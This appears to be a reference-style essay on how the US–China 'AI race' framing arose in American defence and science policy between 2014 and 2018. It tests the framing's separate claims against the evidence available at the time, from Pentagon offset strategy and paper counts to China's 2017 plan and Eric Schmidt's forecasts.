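# The US–China AI race in policy debate before China had strong AI systems

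## What the race claim says and how its timing can be tested

Since about 2015, American officials, company executives and commentators have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. The description is now common in Washington, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". But it came into use years before any Chinese developer had a model close to the best American ones. Some people who study the period think the early speakers gave a timely warning. Others think they described a race that did not yet exist, and perhaps helped to start it.

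The race framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. It is hard to check as stated because the word "race" covers at least four different claims. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors, quotes the opening of the Action Plan, which combines several of them. The plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". Standards, prosperity and military power are separate goals, and a country may lead in one while trailing in another.

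### Four claims in one word

In an arms race, two states build up their military strength in response to each other. Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, spoke of AI in roughly these terms on 5 November 2019, at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Whichever nation harnesses AI first will have a decisive advantage on the battlefield", he said, according to the Department of War's published text (the department is the Pentagon under its present name). He added, "We have to get there first." Esper saw China as the rival and called it America's main "strategic competitor", as Han reported in the South China Morning Post.

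Scholars of war use a stricter definition, and by that standard there was no AI arms race at the time. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 test, which requires two or more nations to raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. For comparison, the article cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

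That comparison is loose, since a share of a budget is not a rate of growth. Wallace's test also concerns military spending as a whole, and AI was too small a part of it to affect the total much, even though AI spending alone grew much faster than his threshold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a narrower count, in which the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Some officials were careful not to say that a race had begun. Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defence, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it".

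*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes what the two militaries were doing as a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, gave the standard AI example. Suppose one army keeps humans in charge of its weapons and its rival hands decisions to machines that are faster but worse at deciding. The first army may feel forced to automate too, leaving both with less control over a war than either wanted. A security dilemma does not require a surge in spending, so it can exist without an arms race. Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack, but the rival's response can cause trouble.

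The milder idea of a contest for economic and scientific leadership reached Congress earlier. On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired what his office called the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence. He warned that "ceding leadership" in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would leave the United States at a technological disadvantage and "could also have implications for national security". In the same remarks, which The Hill reported, he called the United States "the preeminent leader" in the field but said that this "could soon change".

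Cruz's sentence starts with technology and ends with national security. Scholars of international relations call this move securitisation, which means presenting a matter as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that securitisation largely drives the comparison of today's AI rivalry with the Cold War, because officials and pundits see technology with both civilian and military uses as a key to national security. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the practical effect to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A securitising claim can still be true, since AI does have military uses and some threats to national security are real.

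The claim with the highest stakes is that the US and China are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that reports to Congress. In a chapter of its November 2024 annual report, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

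People who speak of this race usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could establish lasting dominance over all rivals. AI that matches human researchers could take over AI research, and each generation of systems would then help to build a better one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this loop could lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The country that owned it might then find weapons or defences that its rivals could not match, which would turn a small head start into a permanent advantage in power.

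Each step is open to doubt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a nuclear-armed rival could still deter a state with superintelligence unless the superintelligence undermined the rival's ability to strike back. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technology of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain any such advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound fast enough to keep followers from catching up, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and hardware and electricity set limits. There is also a precedent for a rival catching up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

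By 2025 the White House defined victory in more commercial terms. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI, said that September that the aim was to have most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that nobody yet knew how to calculate that share. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens (the small units of text that models process) that each country's systems handle, which is especially difficult for Chinese systems. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said at a Pittsburgh event covered by the Washington Examiner that if American companies held, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won".

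Which of these meanings officials adopt affects policy, such as whether Nvidia, the American chip designer, may sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. The sales would help a rival catch up in a race to AGI, but Krishnan argued that in a contest for market share they benefit an American company and take revenue from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Even people who accept the same goal can disagree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued on the same afternoon as Krishnan that such sales defeat their own purpose because the chips improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones.

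Other writers divide the field differently. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and a "race to the bottom". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the United States had to win both an "innovation race" and a "diffusion race", diffusion being the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy or the world. The written version of his testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith 2025), draws the lesson from history that the countries which gain most from a general-purpose technology are often not the ones that invented it. The division into four claims is useful because each involves a different idea of winning and so needs a different kind of evidence.

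### Seven indicators, several dates

That evidence comes from capability indicators, which are measurable signs of a country's strength in AI. One is compute, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Another is frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A model at the frontier on its release may be well behind a year later. Frontier models are also of little use for comparing countries in the years before general-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so nobody could have ranked the US and China this way on the day of Cruz's hearing.

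| Indicator | What it measures | Claim it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | A country's total output of AI research | Scientific leadership |
| Cited papers | Research that other researchers build on | Scientific leadership |
| Researchers | How many skilled people a country has, and how good they are | Scientific leadership, AGI |
| Chips and compute | What a country can make, buy or rent | AGI |
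| Frontier models | Distance between a country's best model and the world's best | AGI, market share |
| Civilian deployment | AI at work in firms, public services and consumer products | Economic leadership, market share |
| Military use | Systems in the field and the money behind them | Arms race |

The date when China became a strong AI power depends on which of these indicators is used. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), China already led the world in the total number of AI papers in May 2025, but the United States still dominated among the most cited ones. The total count therefore puts the date before May 2025, while the count of most cited papers puts it later. The date is July 2026 if the test is a Chinese model taking first place on the Frontend Code Arena, which ranks how well models write the visible parts of websites and apps. The first to do so was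 Kimi K3, released that month by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

The indicators disagree partly because they change at different times. Papers and trained researchers tend to come early, because a country needs them before it can build much. Frontier models come later, and wide use can come later still. Papers, people and government plans therefore give earlier warning, but they sometimes raise a false alarm, since a country can publish a great deal without ever building a leading model. Waiting for results leads to fewer such mistakes but delays the warning. People can choose between indicators on those grounds, but they can also easily pick one to fit a conclusion they have already reached. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that with so many statistics and so little agreement on which ones matter,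 "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

### Three questions for each claim

A fair test of the race framing has to keep out hindsight and stop both critics and defenders from picking the indicator that suits them. This mainly means establishing when the speaker made the claim, what evidence existed on that day, and how the claim turned out.

In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Foreign Policy (2019) summarised his evidence as China's access to vast amounts of data and its heavy investment in AI research. These inputs were reasons to expect China to improve, but they did not show that the United States was losing, and on Wallace's definition there was no arms race to lose. More than six years later, when Kimi K3 came out, Sacks was still warning that America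 was in danger of losing. By then the gap was much smaller. Asia Society puts the two countries' frontier models roughly two to three months apart, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Yang was right that China was catching up, but even with the qualifier "potentially", he was wrong that the United States was losing in 2019.

Cruz made a forecast in 2016, which needed only good grounds for expecting a change. Helberg's statement that China "is racing" towards AGI describes the present, so it needs current evidence of both intention and ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". A Chinese plan to lead the world in AI would support a claim about economic and scientific leadership, but it would not by itself show that Beijing was trying to build AGI before Washington did.

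The question of how things turned out is the least reliable of the three, because the claims may have changed the outcome. If a government acts on a warning and the danger passes, the warning will look false. Arbel and Tokson suggest that talk of a race may instead work as a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. In their account, each side reads the other's investment as hostile and invests more, and the new spending then serves as proof that the race was real. A claim that came true was not necessarily well founded when the speaker made it, so the evidence available at the time must count for more than the result.

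There are two positions on whether the race claim came too early. One, which Transformer sets out, is that people described a race before the evidence supported it, and that this framing owed a good deal to companies that stood to gain from it. The other is that the warnings were timely, because a government that waits for proof that its rival has caught up will act too late.

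## First appearances in US defence and science policy, 2014 to 2016

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the US defence secretary, announced an effort to preserve America's military lead over Russia and China. The Pentagon called it the Third Offset Strategy, and over the following year its planners made AI central to it. By December 2015, almost a year before Cruz's Senate hearing, a senior official was speaking publicly about Chinese investment in AI.

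### Why the Pentagon chose AI

An offset strategy compensates for an opponent's military strength without matching it in kind. The United States had used two against the Soviet Union. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary and the main advocate of a third, described both at a forum in January 2015, transcribed in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015).

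When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, he estimated that the United States and its allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones in Europe. They could not afford that many, so he cut troop numbers and relied on nuclear weapons, in which America had a large lead. The lead shrank as the Soviet Union built its own arsenal. By the 1970s the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer credible, because it risked a general nuclear war.

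The second offset relied on accuracy. In 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, started a study that recommended conventional weapons guided so precisely that they would almost never miss. The agency's engineers combined airborne sensors with missiles that scattered small anti-tank weapons, and demonstrated the system in New Mexico in 1982. Two years later the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded that such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones.

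By 2015, in Work's account, other countries were catching up in guided weapons. Russia and China could strike American ships and bases from far away, which would make it hard for US forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe and move freely once there. Hagel had asked for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, but his list, quoted on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, did not name AI.

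AI became a priority largely because of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The board spent the summer of 2015 studying autonomy, the ability of machines to act without step-by-step human control. Work summarised what every member had told him in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript from that November: "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point". He also said that the Pentagon's own three reviews of future technology agreed with one another 70 to 75 percent of the time.

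*An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) gives the clearest account of the military reasoning. Modern forces fight through battle networks, which connect sensors, commanders and weapons. America's rivals had used technology that anyone could get to build networks nearly as good as its own. The board advised adding AI and autonomous systems to the American networks so that they would find targets and respond faster than rival networks. Some threats, such as cyberattacks, jamming and missiles flying at six times the speed of sound, also leave people too little time to react. Work's plans included software to help commanders make decisions, crewed aircraft flying with drones, and weapons that can operate on their own.

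The planners reached their conclusion because they knew that China had good missiles and believed that AI was about to improve quickly. They could have reached it even if China had done no AI research.

### What Work said about China

US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work raised Chinese AI in a speech on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. "We know that China is investing heavily in robotics and autonomy", he said, according to the transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). He did not say how much China was investing or name any programme or weapon. The rest of the sentence was about Russia, and he supported that example by quoting a general who expected fully robotic units in the near future. He introduced both examples by saying that, according to US intelligence, America's adversaries were "already contemplating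 this move".

Work may have had classified evidence, but his audience could not check it. His public evidence supported a broader claim about military modernisation. In January he said that China's defence budget had grown by double digits almost every year for a decade. In June, as Pellerin (2015) reported for the Pentagon's news service, he described China as a rising power with growing military technical capabilities while opening an institute for the study of Chinese aerospace. A growing budget and better aircraft are weak evidence about AI. They also do not meet Wallace's test for an arms race, since Work said in January that American defence spending had been declining for five years.

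Work also worried about how China and Russia would use the technology. He suggested that authoritarian governments do not trust their own people and so would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had planned to automate its precision-strike system in this way. He called this a hypothesis, and it was about authoritarian governments in general, with nothing specific to Chinese weapons.

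His literal claim about China was modest, though, and concerned only investment. He did not say that China was ahead or even close, or describe a contest that one country would win. Because companies were driving the progress in AI, he expected the results to "be available to everybody" and warned against counting on a lasting advantage. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major army could get radios, aircraft and tanks and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. Breaking Defense reported that he was content to have "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader. He was therefore describing a permanent competition in which rivals keep catching up, which is quite different from a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

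According to Robert Work, the Defense Science Board said, "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not", and added that America should prepare to dominate it. Work told his listeners to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations.

### An early objection

Later that month a contributor to Duck of Minerva argued that America's fear of losing its technological edge was "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because the more the Pentagon pursued this offset, the more likely all sides were to benefit. The post argued that, unlike thermonuclear warheads, which need rare materials and secret knowledge, AI relies on easily obtained materials and public knowledge, and businesses lead its development. The contributor also complained about the cost, comparing it with the roughly $16 billion a year that Canada spent on its entire military.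 This comparison assumed that the Pentagon's whole sum was for AI, robotics and other advanced weapons, which is more than Work had said.

The central objection is better than the arithmetic, but Work had already accepted its premise that AI would spread through commerce. If it did, China would have acquired much of it whether or not the Pentagon spent anything, and American restraint would have achieved little. The objection is stronger when military money pays for something that companies would not have built, or when the Pentagon shows a rival what is worth copying. Work did intend to show rivals some of what the Pentagon had. His policy was to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and the 1982 demonstration had impressed him because the Soviets were watching. An opponent can also learn from a display that frightens it, which makes a security dilemma worse. In December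 2015 this was a prediction, and the post offered no evidence that China was yet reacting to American plans for AI.

### The chart of deep-learning papers

The civilian side of the government then published evidence about Chinese AI research. On 12 October 2016 the White House released two reports on AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), one of the two, contained two charts on deep learning, the methods using many-layered neural networks that were behind recent progress in recognising speech and images.

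On 30 August 2016 the compilers searched the Web of Science Core Collection, a large index of scholarly publications, for "deep learning" or "deep neural net", with a wildcard to include "network" and "networks". They sorted the results by country and plotted them by year from 2007 to 2015. For a second chart, they counted only publications with at least one citation. The United States led at first on both charts, but China had passed it by 2015.

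The size of China's lead is harder to state, because the plan's text gives no total for any country. Its only figure is for the field as a whole, a sixfold rise in the number of articles mentioning deep learning from 2013 to 2015. Readers also dated the change differently. In *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) took the charts to mean that China had moved ahead over the previous two years. Wired dated the change to "sometime in 2013", in a passage that New America's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017) reproduces.

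A count like this is good evidence that many Chinese researchers had quickly taken up a promising method, which matters because people who write papers on deep learning can later build systems with it. But the count omits AI papers that do not use the chosen words, a weakness that MIT Technology Review's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* acknowledged in an editor's note to a similar chart comparing companies. The notes to the 2016 charts also do not explain how the compilers assigned papers with co-authors in more than one country. According to one study that the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators* later cited, more than half of China's AI papers had co-authors in other countries.

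The second chart was meant to measure quality, but it set a very low bar by counting papers with at least one citation. The notes mention no attempt to exclude self-citations. A country that publishes more papers will also tend to have more papers that are cited at least once, so the second chart partly repeats the first. Anonymous commenters made most of these points within days under Slashdot's *China Has Now Eclipsed The US in AI Research*. A count of the most cited papers would have been a better test of quality.

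Even so, China's research was improving in quality as well as volume. *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, an Atlantic article from February 2017, reported that researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted at a major AI conference that Americans had historically dominated. Reviewers choose those papers, so volume alone is less likely to explain the result. The result is consistent with China catching up fast, but it does not show that China had overtaken the United States in AI. Neither the conference nor the charts measured chips, products or weapons.

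### How the headlines changed the claim

The day after the plan came out, the Washington Post ran an article by Fung (2016), *China has now eclipsed us in AI research*. In the text, Fung made the more careful claim that China had "effectively eclipsed" the United States in the number of deep-learning papers published each year. But he also called the quality of the research "striking" and treated a single citation as a sign that a paper was influential.

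Other outlets took the claim further. The South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research* reprinted the article under a more accurate headline, but its subheading described China as edging ahead in a "race to become the top world power in artificial intelligence", and a photo caption began, "Whoever wins the AI race". Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* limited the claim to journal articles that used certain words in its first sentence but, like the Post, not in its headline. Editors presented the results of a search for two phrases in one index as a change in world leadership, mostly through headlines, subheadings and captions.

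Such claims continued after China published its own AI plan in July 2017. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* referred to "numerous unfounded reports" that China had surpassed the United States or led the world in AI. It listed areas where China still lagged, including university programmes, qualified teachers, the number of AI companies and advanced chipmaking.

The White House had not described a race with China. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that the text of the two reports never mentions China, even though it features prominently in the charts. The only comment on the change of leader is a sentence that refers to the "increasingly global nature of research" and adds that the United States no longer led in publications. The plan's stated aim was for the country to "remain a world leader in AI". Its case for public money was that companies neglect research whose benefits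 they cannot keep for themselves, which would be true even without a foreign rival. It was Fung who added that the United States could be at a disadvantage if countries such as China set the terms for how the world uses AI.

The three economists thought the silence was a mistake. They thought a small lead in AI would probably grow, because better systems attract more users, whose data improve the systems further, and because leading researchers attract others. They guessed that officials either did not trust paper counts as a measure of meaningful research or were planning to recruit foreign talent and did not want to say so. Distrust of paper counts would have been a sound reason for caution. But if the economists were right about growing leads, waiting for better measures would have given a lead time to grow. Their reasoning is an early version of the argument that the warnings were timely.

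None of these people was talking about a race to AGI. The plan said that most researchers thought general AI was decades away, and the committee behind the companion report held that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Writers on AI risk disagreed, and some were already thinking about races. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how competing projects might neglect safety to finish first. His reasoning applies to rival companies as well as rival states, so he did not need evidence about China and did not present any.

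## How the race became a common phrase in 2017 and 2018

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017. Robert Work's speeches and the headlines of October 2016 show that the fears began slightly earlier, but they had not spread far beyond defence and science policy. They spread more widely after July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By the end of 2018, American newspapers, congressional committees and technology executives regularly discussed the race.

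### AlphaGo in China

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, Google's London subsidiary, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. Quartz noted that as recently as 2014 such a win had seemed a decade away. In May 2017 AlphaGo won every game of a match against China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, at Wuzhen, near Shanghai. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

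Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that these defeats contributed to the ambitions of the July plan. The two had helped to shape the plan, according to an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017). *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI, reports that Lee Sedol's defeat led to high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Influential PLA strategists took the defeat as proof that AI could play a large part in wartime decisions, though Kania found some of the PLA's enthusiasm for AI "perhaps irrational".

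Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business in China, watched the reaction to Ke Jie's match from Beijing. In a piece published by Asia Society, he called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Allen explained the comparison most clearly in December 2017, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. In his view, AlphaGo showed China the same about AI.

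The matches probably raised China's ambitions more than they started them. In May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost, the Chinese government issued a three-year AI plan to carry out a 2015 economic policy. Officials had probably begun work on it before the match. The plan's stated purpose was to support new businesses and economic growth, according to *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

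### The plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out the plan's targets in three steps.

| Year | Target for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
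| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels, with China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Kania converted the 2030 target for the core industry to about $150 billion.

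In its AI plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said China should build a "first-mover advantage". This is good evidence that Beijing sought economic and scientific leadership. But much of the plan concerns domestic uses of AI in factories, hospitals, courts and city traffic, and its numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry.

The plan has a short section on defence, which covers what the translators call "military-civilian integration". The State Council wanted universities, research institutes, companies and arms makers to share their work, so that AI could support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania takes to cover war-gaming and simulation. It also wanted military technology to reach civilian firms. The section doesn't name any weapons or give a budget. In the plan's opening pages, the council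 also describes China's position as increasingly complex and AI as a way to protect national security.

In the same plan, the State Council acknowledged that China was behind. It claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in AI papers and patents. But it admitted that the country lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and that it had far too few leading researchers. Some Americans still cited the plan as proof of Chinese strength.

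The plan's translators disagreed about how much it mattered. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre argued that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear goal and this was closer to a list of wishes for Santa, with some passages included only to keep rival ministries happy. He thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, so it was a mistake to see the plan as a bid for world domination. But he also warned against dismissing it, because leaders had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it.

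Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as an attempt by a science ministry with declining influence to stay relevant. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, mostly because of its private companies and perhaps regardless of the plan. Kania, the fourth translator, was more worried. She pointed to the plan's detailed research agenda and the money behind it, and thought China might surpass the United States.

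The Axios headline, which described China as declaring "AI war", did not reflect this disagreement. The article itself was more careful. It gave the correct targets for 2020 and 2030 and included the caveat that nobody had comprehensive figures for Chinese spending.

### Who was answering whom

Several Americans recognised that China's plan resembled their own government's work. In February 2018 the New York Times called it "remarkably similar" to the AI reports that the Obama administration had released in late 2016, in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (archived by News Sniffer). Kania told the paper that the American reports "were seemingly the impetus" for the Chinese strategy. Foreign Policy had published an opinion piece making the same point in September 2017, titled *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future*.

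According to the Times, both governments wanted to spend more on long-term research, train more specialists, recruit foreign ones and persuade companies to share data. Almost any country would include these measures in an AI plan, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing. Kania's judgement is stronger evidence because she had helped to translate the plan and followed Chinese work on AI closely, although the word "seemingly" shows that it was an inference. The State Council gave her judgement some support when it wrote that the major developed countries "are taking the development of AI as a major strategy" and that China therefore had to seize the initiative.

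Even so, the American reports cannot have started Chinese AI policy, which begins earlier in Kania's own chronology. The industrial programme Made in China 2025, from May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. That same year, Robin Li (Li Yanhong), the head of the search company Baidu, called for a national "China Brain" project. The three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, and a national science plan that also called for progress in AI came out in August, two months before the first of the White House reports. The American reports may have helped turn a set of industrial policies into a national strategy with a date for world leadership.

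The influence is clearer on the military side. Kania found that PLA researchers had closely followed the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy. The PLA had already fallen behind once, when the American military adopted information technology, and the researchers feared a "technological surprise attack" and a new "generational gap" between the two forces. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Chinese military's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

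The Duck of Minerva post of December 2015 had predicted this kind of Chinese reaction without evidence, and the reaction fits a security dilemma. China might have pursued military AI even if Washington had shown restraint, because the PLA had been trying for decades to close the gap with the US military and could also learn from AlphaGo. But the many Americans who treated July 2017 as the start of a race had missed several earlier steps, including some by the United States.

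### Eric Schmidt's three dates

The most quoted forecast of the period came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. At a CNAS conference in Washington on 1 November 2017, he said he had read China's AI strategy and called it "pretty simple". He said that by 2020 the Chinese would "have caught up", by 2025 they would "be better than us", and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He then pointed out that the Chinese government had said so itself, according to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

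Schmidt presented the Chinese government's goals as predictions and overstated two of them. The government's target for 2020 does amount to catching up, but its target for 2025 covers only "some" technologies and applications, and becoming the world's main centre of innovation is a more modest goal than dominating whole industries.

When an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain a dominant AI power in five years, he replied, "I'm assuming that our lead will continue over the next five years". He thought China might reach about the same level by the end of that time, in late 2022, but found it "hard to see" how it could have passed the United States by then. His own forecast conflicts with the three dates, because the first has China level in 2020.

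Before the session ended, a State Department official misstated the stronger version of the claim, telling Schmidt, "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020", and asked about limits on technology to prevent an arms race. Schmidt did not correct the date but questioned the idea of an arms race, saying that even a Chinese lead would not necessarily mean there was one.

Journalists mostly reported the three dates as Schmidt's own prediction. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) did so in its headline, although the article mentioned the plan and his dislike of the term "arms race". On Military.com, *Google Exec* (2017) kept the prediction conditional, saying that China would pull ahead if America did not change its mindset. The Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* attributed the ambition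 to the Chinese military, although Schmidt had spoken of commercial as well as military aims. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a sceptical essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding that Foreign Affairs published a year later, also quoted all three dates as Schmidt's warning without mentioning that he was summarising a Chinese document.

Schmidt also pointed out that Chinese programmers won many of the top places in international coding contests, and that China's leading computer scientists had all come to Wuzhen to watch AlphaGo play. These were reasonable grounds for expecting China to improve. He was right on the narrower point when he told the audience, "You're crazy to treat them as somehow second class citizens."

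His remedies would have helped his company, which is a reason to examine his evidence closely. He asked for more federal money for basic research and easier immigration for foreign scientists, and he said openly that he wanted Iranian computer scientists working for Google. Both policies would have made sense without a Chinese rival. He also thought it was too early to regulate AI, and he was doubtful about restricting exports because the mathematics was widely known and AI had no equivalent of fissile material to control.

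### Whose Sputnik moment?

Schmidt told the conference that the United States had reached a Sputnik moment. After the Soviet launch, he said, Washington created NASA, and it built the interstate highways in the same decade. He wanted a similar national effort and did not mind whether fear or ambition produced it. In a Breaking Defense interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017), Robert Work, who had by then left the Pentagon, also called for a response at the highest levels of government, as after Sputnik. A sponsored article in The Atlantic from the consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, quoted by Transformer, described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

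The comparison has an obvious flaw. In 1957 the Soviet Union had put a satellite in orbit and the United States had not, whereas in 2017 China had published a plan to catch up. Allen accepted this. By his own account of what made Sputnik frightening, only China had gone through such a moment, since it "overall remains behind the United States and its allies". (He was less careful with the plan itself, writing that China had announced it would lead the world by 2025, five years earlier than the actual target.)

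But Allen thought this made the American position worse. He argued that a country that is ahead gets no shock to make it act, and that if the United States waited for one, "it will likely be too late". He considered Chinese dominance likely unless American policy changed on a large scale. This is the strongest case for the argument that warnings must come early, because Allen was warning about a trend and government spending plans in both countries gave his warning some support. The Trump administration had proposed cutting federal research funding by 15 percent, according to figures the Times cited, and Allen wrote that the cuts included a tenth of the National Science Foundation's AI budget. One Chinese regional government had promised $5 billion for AI, and Beijing's city government had promised $2 billion for an AI development park.

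For comparison, the Obama administration counted about $1 billion of federal AI research in 2015. The Trump administration counted $3 billion for 2017, but admitted that it might not be measuring the same thing. Promises by local governments also differ from research spending. The figures justified concern about American cuts, but they were far too rough to show that China was about to dominate.

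### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

Schmidt and Allen argued in public, from documents anyone could read. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker reported a very different kind of claim from the same year. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) recounts that their investigation dealt with whether people close to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, trusted him.

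According to Transformer's summary of the report, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Kanchwala (2026), describing the same report in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of any such programme. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

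This reporting describes private conversations from some nine years earlier, and Transformer's summary includes no response from Altman or OpenAI. The official's remark about a sales pitch is a judgement about Altman's motive, and Altman could have believed what he said.

The claim does not fit well with what was public at the time. The Manhattan Project was a secret, centrally run effort to build one weapon, while China's July 2017 plan was public, had dozens of aims and left much of the work to companies. By these accounts, the officials could find no evidence of a secret programme. One could still have existed alongside the public plan, but a person who asks a government for billions of dollars because of a foreign programme needs some evidence that it exists.

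OpenAI's public case was milder. In February 2018 its policy chief, Jack Clark, complained to the New York Times that the United States had no central national strategy for AI and that the government was not giving the technology "full-throated support, including financial support". He did not mention a Chinese AGI project in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

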